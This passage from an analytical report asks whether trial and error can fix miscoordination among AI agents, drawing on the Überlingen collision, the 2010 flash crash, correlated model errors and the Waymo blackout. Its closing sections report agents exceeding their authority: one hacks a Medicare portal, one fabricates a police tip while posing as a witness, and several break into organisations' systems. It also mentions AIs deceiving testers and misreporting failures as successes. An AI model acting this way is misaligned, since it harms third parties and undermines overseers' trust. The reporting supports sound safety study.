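Trivedi and colleagues also argue that waiting puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that by the time a technology's harms are undeniable, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. Sweden's switch to driving on the right, which became far more expensive while the country waited, fits this pattern. Still, nobody can prepare for every imagined disaster, so waiting is sensible when the first failure will be small and the agents will be easy to change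 afterwards.

### Why a company may refuse a worthwhile fix

Even a company that knew the exact risk might not pay to remove it. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss, and its maker could remove the danger for $3 million a year. The expected loss to society is $10 million a year, so the fix is worth more than three times its price. But if the company is worth $1 billion, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $1 million a year, so on average it saves $2 million a year by skipping the fix and risking bankruptcy.

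The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), which takes its title from the legal term for people who can't pay what a court awards against them. The problem arises even if courts always identify the right company and make it pay everything it has. Such a company also has little reason to buy insurance, because full cover would cost at least $10 million a year and most of that would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on other people.

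Governments could require the insurance. If an insurer expected to pay out $10 million a year for a company without the fix, it would charge far less once the company made the fix, so the company would make it. But the insurer would have to know the risk. By the rule of three, it would take 3,000 years without a disaster to show that the yearly chance of one was below 1 in 1,000. Insurers would therefore have to rely on engineers' judgement, and so would a regulator that ordered companies to make the fix.

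The largest AI companies are worth far more than $10 billion and could pay for a loss of that size. In this example, any company worth more than $3 billion would choose the fix. But small companies also make agents, and no company could pay for a large enough disaster.

Competition can make the problem worse. A company that refuses the fix has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without the disaster, and it saves $30 million over that time. It can use the money to cut its prices, while a careful competitor has higher costs and no better record to show customers. Trivedi and colleagues accept that markets can weed out uncooperative systems, but only where companies deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, and where the bad systems lose out before the damage builds up. With a disaster that comes once in 1,000 years, nearly all the careless companies would survive long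 enough to set the market price.

### Two crews, two rules

It took a collision to settle a question in aviation that pilots and regulators had known about for years. This happened in a field that should be good at correcting rare failures, since crews share the danger with their passengers, aircraft carry recorders, and investigators publish what they find.

Many airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. Each aircraft's unit exchanges signals with those nearby and calculates whether they will pass too close. At cruising height, it alerts the crew about 48 seconds before the closest point and gives an instruction about 35 seconds before. The two units coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend". *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, explains that this makes sense only if every crew obeys. But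 at the time, TCAS didn't automatically pass its instructions to air traffic controllers, so a controller could unknowingly order the opposite. Pilots therefore all needed the same rule for which instruction to follow.

On 31 January 2001, a controller ordered a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 that had just left Tokyo to descend. The aircraft's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, instructed the crew to climb, but the captain kept descending. A DC-10 from the same airline was approaching, and its captain followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The two aircraft carried 676 people. Jeziorski, writing for the aviation news site FlightGlobal, reported that they passed 10 metres apart, although investigators later arrived at a larger figure. According to *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, a summary of the case, the 747's crew avoided a collision with a manoeuvre that caused 100 injuries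 on board.

The cause was publicly known. Jeziorski's early account included the contradictory instructions. A report on the incident released that June also included them, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001).

Seventeen months after the near miss, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a Boeing 757 were approaching each other at right angles over Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were flying at about 36,000 feet. The Tupolev was taking 60 passengers and nine crew from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing was carrying freight and two pilots. One controller in Zurich was handling both aircraft from one desk and a delayed arrival from another. BFU reconstructed the last minute from the recorders:

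| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller doesn't hear |
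| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another pilot answered that the controller was "guiding us down". The Boeing's crew followed its TCAS instruction. Investigators concluded that each crew was following the procedures it had learned, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*.

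The planes would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed the same rule. If both had obeyed the controller, the Boeing would have stayed level, since the controller had not told it to descend, and the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. If both had obeyed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended. The crews differed only in their conventions. They had the same goal, and their TCAS units, made by the same manufacturer, exchanged messages correctly.

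As a safeguard, TCAS could reverse its instructions when a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only once the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in height in the new direction. These two were descending at almost the same height, so TCAS never reversed its instructions.

### What people knew before the collision

The right rule existed well before either event. BFU traces it through a long list of manuals and regulations, many of which contradicted each other:

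| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1997 | The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sends governments clear guidance on responding to TCAS, but its own rules partly contradict it |
| October 1998 | A group of European regulators advises pilots to follow TCAS if a controller's order conflicts with it |
| January 2001 | The two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collide |
| October 2001 | The FAA publishes guidance that BFU later calls clear and unambiguous |
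| July 2002 | The aircraft collide over Überlingen |
| November 2003 | ICAO's rules begin to require pilots to follow TCAS even against a controller's order |

The European advice of 1998 covered exactly the situation over Überlingen, but it didn't legally bind either airline because neither came from a member country. ICAO's clear warning against doing the opposite of what TCAS advised was in a volume of mainly technical specifications, while its rules for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left the decision to their judgement. The Tupolev's manual described controllers' instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions but also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS, so the crew couldn't comply with both passages once the controller's instruction conflicted with that of TCAS.

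When the aircraft collided, Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic management in Europe, was already preparing a warning to pilots. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) came out after the collision and describes five events in which a poor response to TCAS made flying less safe, including one in which a controller gave the opposite instruction. Later that July, Fullbrook (2002) reported that the investigators of the Japanese near miss wanted international rules to give TCAS priority over controllers.

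Rarity explains part of the delay. A collision required a controller to notice the danger late and order the opposite manoeuvre just before TCAS issued its own instruction. BFU assumes that the Tupolev's crew would have obeyed TCAS if the controller hadn't already told them to descend. Few pilots ever had to choose between a controller and TCAS. According to their airline, the Tupolev's pilots had never received a TCAS instruction in flight, and the simulators available to the airline couldn't reproduce one. An airline could therefore fly for years with the wrong rule and never have a collision.

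Divided authority explains more of it. Regulators, airlines and the manufacturer each wrote their own instructions and could improve only their own. When the FAA clarified its guidance in 2001, crews trained on it became more likely to obey TCAS. That helped when the other crew also obeyed it, but it did not protect them from a crew that had learned to obey the controller.

A correction can also miss the main cause. In May 2001, the same Zurich controller had let two aircraft get too close, and Swiss investigators noted that no second controller had been there to catch the mistake. The company responded by adding a distance scale to the radar screens, but still allowed one controller to work alone at night. On the night of the collision, maintenance work had left the controller without the scale, the visual collision alert or the main telephone line. Controllers in Karlsruhe tried that line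 eleven times to give a warning.

This case is evidence against relying on experience, but it is also evidence that some rare failures can be foreseen. European regulators had the right rule more than two years before the near miss over Japan, but it took a disaster to get everyone in aviation to adopt it. Even then, *ACAS II Bulletin* (2022) was still urging pilots to follow TCAS 21 years after the near miss. Companies that make AI agents don't even have an equivalent of ICAO to tell them which rule to adopt.

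### Should research focus on what trial and error can't fix?

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) presents the best-known argument in AI safety about the limits of iterative correction. Wentworth accepts that trying things and fixing what goes wrong works well in most technical fields. If it also works for AI safety, people will probably survive whatever researchers do now, so those who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

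Some of Wentworth's reasons for expecting a breakdown apply to miscoordination. One is that a harm may appear only after long use on a large scale. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but no ordinary laboratory test could reveal its effect on people's minds. A test would have needed decades of exposure across a large population, which is what happened when everybody used the petrol. A failure that occurs once in a billion encounters between agents would be just as hard to find before release, although it might be much more obvious once it happened.

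Another reason is that people may remove the signs of a problem instead of the problem. In Wentworth's example, a manager rewards programmers for reducing error messages, so they write software that fails silently. Similarly, if a company trained its purchasing agents to minimise complaints, they might learn to report every order as a success. The company would then discover a duplicate order only when the second delivery arrived. Wentworth thinks that the common method of training AIs on people's ratings of their behaviour has this flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters.

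People may also not know what to check. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, then sharing the plans without asking whether the design could become a bomb. The clinic and the wholesaler made a similar but much smaller mistake when neither asked what silence meant.

Wentworth's other reasons matter less for miscoordination. Agents that share a goal have little reason to hide a mismatch from each other, whereas an AI might behave well in tests to deceive its makers. The clinic also knew that it wanted one delivery, even though people may be unsure what they want from AI in general. Trial and error is therefore relatively well suited to fixing miscoordination, except where the failures are rare, slow or hidden.

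Some critics of the essay object that focusing on problems that resist trial and error makes sense only if researchers can make progress on them some other way. Most technical progress has come from trial and error, so the problems that resist it most may also be the ones where effort achieves least. This objection is fair for failures that nobody can describe, but it is weaker for the TCAS problem, which regulators solved on paper.

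Critics also argue that trial and error can work partially. Researchers can often turn a problem that is hard to test into one that is easier to test, or test the parts of a system separately and replace the dangerous ones with harmless substitutes. Two companies could test their agents' cancellation rules on thousands of imaginary orders without spoiling any vaccine. An airline with the right simulator could have given its crews contradictory instructions and watched what they did. In both cases, somebody first has to suspect where the problem is, but that is much easier than accumulating 3 million encounters.

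Harms (2025), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, asks whether careful testing could turn a fairly obedient AI into one that reliably lets people correct it. Harms groups the dangers into sudden jumps in ability, deception, and confusion about the goal, and guesses that these have a 25, 50 and 70 per cent chance, respectively, of ruining the attempt. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. Harms concludes that success is unlikely but possible, whereas Wentworth is sure that the attempt would fail. The figures are guesses about a much harder problem than miscoordination, but the calculation is like Critch's in showing that several separate dangers can make failure likely even when none of them is certain to cause it.

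In the discussion that followed, a commenter who appears to be Wentworth conceded that market feedback can keep people in a field honest when a fair share of customers can recognise problems. Nurses can recognise two robots stuck in a doorway, but the Tupolev's passengers had no practical way of knowing which instruction their pilots would follow, or that the other aircraft's crew had learned a different rule.

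## What happens when failures are fast or strike many agents at once?

Some failures are common enough to learn from but do most of their damage before anyone can step in. Suppose two companies' purchasing agents start duplicating each other's orders. The harm before correction is the number of failures per minute multiplied by the minutes until somebody acts. At 50 failures a minute, an engineer who stops the agents after two minutes limits the damage to 100 duplicate orders. If the failures start on a Friday evening and nobody checks until Monday evening, the agents will place 216,000 duplicate orders.

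The engineer can stop the fault without understanding it. Finding the cause may take weeks, but the damage depends on how soon somebody notices and switches the agents off. An automatic stop that acted within 15 seconds would allow only 12 or 13 duplicates.

This calculation assumes a steady rate. If failures set off further failures and the number of new ones doubled every minute, one failure in the first minute would lead to a total of 1,023 after ten minutes and more than a million after 20. Responding after 20 minutes instead of ten would then result in about a thousand times the harm.

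### The stock market crash of May 2010

Competing firms' programs have traded with each other at high speed on US stock markets for many years, so these markets are a test of whether people correct fast failures. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010) describes the findings of investigators at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, and at its counterpart for futures.

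At 2:32 p.m. a large investor began selling 75,000 futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The investor used a program that had no limits on price or time. Buyers were already scarce. They had been offering to buy about 100,000 contracts that morning, but only 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 roughly four minutes later. The price fell 5 per cent in five minutes.

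Much of the trading at the worst moment came from programs passing contracts back and forth. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* cites official figures showing that high-frequency traders, whose programs can trade many times a second, traded over 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The futures price soon recovered, but the trouble had spread to individual shares and funds. Hundreds of them fell to absurd prices, some as low as a penny. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent at one point and 36 per cent a minute later, then rose by more than 25 per cent in five minutes.

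When investigators asked trading firms why they hadn't bought such bargains, many said they had cut back or stopped trading because they had reached their own risk limits or couldn't tell whether the prices were real or a data fault. Stopping was sensible for a single firm, but many firms had automatic pauses, which started at different times and worked in different ways. Berman compared this to a stadium where everyone can see if they all stand or all sit, but not if half stand and half sit.

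The crash was only partly due to miscoordination. Trading firms compete for the same profits, and a huge sale would have pushed prices down under any set of pause rules. But the mismatch between the pauses was a coordination problem within that competition, and a common rule could fix it.

### How long the correction took

Regulators and exchanges did correct the problem, in several steps. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Thirteenth Amendment* (2017) and the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) give most of the dates:

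| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2010 | Prices crash and recover |
| By October 2010 | Exchanges pause trading in many large stocks if the price moves 10 per cent within five minutes |
| April 2011 | Exchanges propose limits on how far each stock's price can move |
| April 2013 | The limits start to apply |
| February 2014 | Exchanges finish introducing the limits |
| August 2015 | The limits halt trading more than 1,200 times in one morning |
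| November 2017 | Exchanges adopt a common way to restart trading |
| April 2019 | The SEC makes the limits permanent |

The limits can stop trading automatically. Under the current rules, if a large company's shares have traded at an average of $25 over the past five minutes, nobody may trade them below $23.75 or above $26.25. If the lowest price at which anyone offers to sell falls to $23.75, traders have 15 seconds to buy or cancel those offers. Otherwise trading in that stock stops for at least five minutes on every exchange. More than 90 per cent of these countdowns end within five seconds, according to the SEC.

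Berman acknowledged that limits of this kind treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. That is also why exchanges could introduce the first pauses within months, since they could limit the damage from the next crash without knowing what would trigger it.

The limits then caused problems of their own. On 24 August 2015, after heavy selling in Asia, they triggered 1,278 trading halts, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's. Trading in these products halted more than three times each on average, and trading in some securities halted again within a minute of reopening.

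The exchanges had agreed on how to stop trading but not on how to restart it. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a commentary from the fund industry's trade body, says that one exchange held an auction and limited how far the reopening price could move, while others set the price differently. Some exchanges sent waiting orders back to brokers, and others kept them. The ICI had a motive to blame the exchanges because some observers were blaming the funds. But the heads of two exchange groups also blamed the trading rules, and the exchanges later changed them.

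A separate safeguard made things worse by delaying trading on the New York Stock Exchange in nearly half of the securities that the funds held, so traders lacked the current prices they needed to value the funds. The delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung wildly, and all of those stocks had opened on time.

The exchanges took 27 months to introduce the remedy. Since November 2017, trading has normally restarted only through an auction on the exchange that lists the stock, and the auction lasts longer if buyers and sellers can't agree on a price within set limits.

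Another flaw affected the limits on ordinary days. If a stock opened without a trade, the system could measure later price moves from an inaccurate starting point and halt trading unnecessarily. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of halts fell by more than 75 per cent after exchanges corrected this in July 2016, so most of the earlier halts were probably unnecessary.

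The record supports the optimists in one important respect, because the limits replaced a rare crash with small daily interruptions that operators can learn from. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 10,763 halts that year and finds no need to adjust the limits. Operators get much less practice with severe days. When the SEC made the limits permanent in 2019, no morning as bad as the one in August 2015 had yet tested the new procedure for restarting trading.

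The exchanges also had advantages that makers of AI agents lack. One regulator had authority over all of them and could collect their records, though this took three months because every exchange stored its data differently. Even with that help, the exchanges needed almost three years to introduce the limits. A marketplace for AI agents could copy the automatic stop more quickly, but it would also have to set a rule for restarting. Otherwise, one company's agent might cancel its unfinished orders after a halt while its partner's agent waited for them to arrive.

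### A thousand agents and one shared fault

When funds stopped trading in August 2015, the stops were correlated. In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy (2016) found that the quarter of funds whose prices usually followed the S&P 500 most closely were 21 times as likely to stop as the quarter that followed it least. Correlated failures, in which many systems fail together because they share a cause, can be very hard to predict.

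Suppose a crisis, such as a network outage, puts 1,000 agents under strain, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, about 10 fail. The number varies little between crises, and is from 4 to 16 about 96 per cent of the time.

Now suppose half of each agent's risk comes from a hidden flaw that all of them share. In one crisis out of 200, the flaw disables all 1,000 agents. In each of the other 199, about five fail. Each agent is as reliable as before, and the average number of failures per crisis is still 10.

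| | Average failures per crisis | Failures in an ordinary crisis | Failures in a bad crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | 10 | About 10 | More than 20, less than once in 600 crises |
| One flaw shared by all agents | 10 | About 5 | All 1,000, once in 200 crises |
| Five models, each with its own flaw | 10 | About 5 | At least 200, once in 40 crises |

Anyone who judged the agents by ordinary experience would prefer the ones with the shared flaw, because they seem to fail half as often. The chance that the flaw had never caused a mass failure would still be 90 per cent after 20 crises and 61 per cent after 100. By the rule of three, it would take about 600 crises without a mass failure to be 95 per cent confident that the risk was below 1 in 200 per crisis.

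Agents that fail at the same time can also do more harm than the same number failing separately. If ten hospitals lose their ordering agents, neighbouring hospitals can lend them supplies, but if every hospital loses its agent on the same day, none has staff or stock to spare.

In the last row of the table, the 1,000 agents are divided equally among five models with unrelated flaws. Some model then fails about five times as often as the single shared model did, but each failure usually affects only 200 agents. Trial and error works much better with these smaller, more frequent failures than with a rare disaster. But dividing the agents helps only if the models' flaws really are unrelated.

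### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Models from different companies share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, pairs agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with about 13 per cent by chance.

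Models from the same company were more alike, as one would expect. Surprisingly, more accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and designs differed. If that trend continues, buying from several companies will give less protection as models improve.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than from a flaw the models share. Some wrong answers are tempting to everyone, and if the answer key is mistaken, two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Accurate models make few real mistakes, so such questions would account for a larger share of their apparent errors. The comparison with random guessing therefore probably overstates how much the models have in common.

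In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but it was often outvoted.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. If three equally good forecasters have errors with correlation *r*, averaging their forecasts is as useful as averaging 3/(1 + 2*r*) independent ones. A company that consulted all three models for safety would therefore get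 the equivalent of about 1.2 independent forecasts, compared with between 1.9 and 2.5 from three people.

All of these studies tested models on questions, not on joint tasks with other agents. Shared mistakes would matter most in a crisis that depended on something many models get wrong, such as whether an unusual legal notice cancels a contract. Nobody can infer from an error rate on exam questions how often such a crisis will happen.

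### When everyone chooses the best model

Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same model. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if every field has the same crop variety.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by firms that each used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all of them would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. When each firm picked one of the language models at random, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If all the firms used one model, the figure would be 75 per cent.

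Theorists disagree about how harmful this is. Kim and colleagues cite work by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which hiring firms can end up worse off when they rely on the same algorithm. They also cite Peng and Garg, who argue that applicants can benefit on average. The firms still fill about the same number of jobs, and the applicants every firm wants can choose among several offers.

That reply holds only if the number of jobs to fill is fixed. It doesn't apply to a crisis, because a mass failure of agents doesn't leave others better off in the same way. Suppose one model fails in 0.9 per cent of crises and its nearest competitor in 1 per cent. Each hospital in a region has good reason to buy the better one. If they all do, a single flaw can disable every hospital there, and none of them considered that when choosing. This is an externality, and the hospitals may create it even if they all care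 about their patients.

A company has some reason to use a different agent from its competitors. If every other wholesaler's agent failed, the one whose agent still worked would get all the orders. In another model that Kim and colleagues cite, by Raghavan, a firm can do better by choosing a different language model from its competitors' than by choosing the most accurate one. That incentive is weak if shared failures are so rare that most managers will never see one.

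Variety also has a price, because agents built on different models may be worse at working together. In the signalling game described earlier, programs did very well with copies of themselves and badly with programs from other companies' models. If several models have equal shares of a large market and agents meet at random, the two risks move in opposite directions:

| Models in use | Encounters between different models | Agents that one model's flaw could disable |
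|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% |

The two percentages always add up to 100, so reducing one risk increases the other by the same amount. The real choice is less stark than the table suggests. Copies of one model can also coordinate badly, especially when they need to do different things, as the two hospital agents did with the saline. If different models share many of their flaws, the last column understates how many agents could fail at once. A market with several models could then have the drawbacks of both arrangements, because models can disagree about an arbitrary convention, such as which light means "cat", while making the same mistakes about facts.

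One solution is a written rule, which agents built on different models can all follow. But every agent then shares the rule, so a mistake in it affects them all. The faulty starting prices on the stock market were such a mistake, and they caused unnecessary halts whichever firm was trading.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut off electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the city's transportation authority, SFCTA. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three of the taxis got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes.

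Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars had instructions to treat a dark traffic light as a junction where every driver must stop and take turns. A car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The company says that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

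This can happen quickly. Suppose a support team can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 20. It could handle four times its usual demand without long waits. If a power cut raises demand to 150 a minute, the backlog grows by 50 requests a minute. After an hour, 3,000 cars would be waiting, and the next car to ask would wait half an hour. Each car would be behaving cautiously, and an inspector who tested a single car at a dark junction would find that it worked.

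In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, called the event an "operational management failure" in handling so many vehicles that needed help at once.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests early on, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Those outages tested whether cars could handle dark junctions, but the fleet was smaller then, and too few cars needed help at once to overload the support team.

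Waymo responded quickly. During the power cut it suspended its service and told its cars to pull over and park. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that the company gave its explanation the following Tuesday, three days after the fire. By then Waymo was already updating its fleet so that cars would be told about power cuts in their area and could cross dark junctions more decisively.

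This is good evidence for the feedback argument. The failure was obvious, and although it delayed an ambulance, the company could recover and learn from it. By contrast, the stock exchanges took 27 months to put a common way of restarting trading into use. Waymo owned all the cars, wrote their software and held all their records, so it didn't have to persuade a competitor, share the cost or work out whose product was to blame.

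However, the account of the cause and the remedy comes mainly from Waymo. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that when state regulators questioned the company in January, its representative said stalled cars had blocked emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", but the company didn't say how many cars had stalled. The update also deals specifically with power cuts. An earthquake or a mobile network failure could make thousands of cars request help for a different reason, and the support team might fall behind again.

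Such a failure would be harder to fix in a city where five companies ran taxis. Each company could update its own cars within days, but a car ready to cross a junction might still be stuck behind a competitor's car waiting for permission. The stuck car might then ask its own company's support team for help, adding to a second company's backlog. Neither company could see the whole chain of events in its own records, and speeding up one support team would not clear the junction.

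## Can near misses and simulated crises replace the missing experience?

People who expect miscoordination to fix itself have a good answer to the problem of rare and sudden failures. Companies can study near misses and simulate crises instead of waiting for a real failure.

Near misses help because they are much more common than actual losses. Suppose two purchasing agents disagree about what silence means in one deal out of 10,000, and a nurse who checks the delivery calendar catches the resulting duplicate order 299 times out of 300. Every 3 million deals would then produce, on average, 299 near misses and one case of spoiled vaccines.

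| Event | How often | Deals needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate order, caught or not | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Duplicate order that nobody catches | 1 in 3 million | 9 million |

A clinic that counts the cancelled duplicates as well as the spoiled vaccines will discover the mismatch about 300 times sooner. But a nurse who cancels a duplicate has lost nothing and has little reason to tell anybody. The figures also hold only if the nurse misses duplicates at random. If most duplicates happen in flu season, when nobody has time to check the calendar, vaccines will spoil more often than the clinic would estimate from its near misses.

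### How aviation collects near misses

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach. The crew thought this allowed them to descend at once, while the controller was relying on the crew to stay above high ground. American investigators blamed unclear procedures that had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of each other's responsibilities. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. According to *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model*, that airline quickly warned its own crews, but nobody told other airlines.

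The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. After six months it had received no reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union explained that its members would not confess to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore asked NASA to collect the reports, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976.

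Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators can send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA analysts remove anything that identifies the reporter and share the rest with the industry. The FAA pays for the system and offers reporters limited immunity. The FAA can still record a violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their licence. The immunity covers only unintentional violations and excludes crimes and accidents. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* adds that the person must report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it, and that the FAA must not have found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

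NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected more than 2 million reports, including 91,970 in 2016 (NASA, 2017). By 2017, analysts had issued over 6,350 alerts based on some 1,485,000 reports, or about one alert for every 234 reports. NASA's *program briefing* explains that the alerts go to people who can correct the problem. Some airlines run their own versions of the system, and the FAA gives limited immunity to pilots who use them.

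The contrast with the failed scheme of 1975 is good evidence that immunity and a neutral recipient persuade people to report. It is harder to show that the reports save lives. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved, and no comparable country went without those improvements. The number of reports doesn't reliably measure danger, since it also rises when people become more willing to report.

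Reports are also useless if nobody acts on them. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found records of 15,214 occasions in just over three years when a helicopter and an airliner there had been within about a nautical mile of each other horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The danger was visible in these records before the crash, as it had been in public reports of the near miss over Japan before the Überlingen collision.

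### Does AI have anything similar?

AI has public collections of incidents, but the AI Incident Database relies on published reports, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, gathers incidents automatically from the news. An event can appear in these collections only if a journalist hears about it and finds it newsworthy, which is unlikely for a duplicate order that was cancelled.

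Companies also publish some of their own failures. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, set out a voluntary process for investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or worrying ways. OpenAI decides which cases qualify, whereas a pilot can report to NASA without an employer's permission.

The 2026 disclosures show how long a company can take to find a failure and tell the people affected:

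| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Company told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare data portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Anthropic models break into three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic model breaks into a fourth organisation's systems | January | August | By 9 September |

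In the Medicare case, 83 days passed between the breach and OpenAI's notice to the Australian government. An agent researching medical spending had hacked into a government statistics service and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to tell anyone in the government. It had wanted to finish investigating first, according to Smalley and Greig's *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (2026). OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

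OpenAI emailed the notice at 2:42 a.m. to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and nobody in the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. It took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. An agreed contact on each side would have saved much of that time.

Anthropic took 81 days to detect and report a false police tip submitted by its model Claude Haiku 4.5. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a site about unsolved murders, posing as someone who might know about a case. The website marked the tip as spam, so it did no direct harm, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). For the first 72 days, Anthropic did not know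 that the model had sent the tip.

These incidents are failures of single agents rather than miscoordination, because no second agent misunderstood the first and the websites' owners were not willing participants. The incidents matter here because they show how quickly two leading companies notice and report trouble when only their own records are involved. The victims didn't speed this up, since the police knew nothing until Anthropic told them, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in. A failed order between two companies' agents would at least leave a customer waiting for a delivery, but finding the cause could take longer because neither company would have the whole record.

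### One company's failure as another's warning

The same disclosures contain the best evidence for the optimists. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by the next day Anthropic had found all three break-ins by its own models, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. It sent notices three days after that. One company's disclosure had led a competitor to discover its own hidden failures in less than a week. TWA's crew needed this kind of sharing between companies in 1974.

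AI companies can also keep a transcript of nearly everything an agent does in testing, a resource aviation didn't have in 1974. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs and found six, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems, or about one in 23,500. It missed some transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

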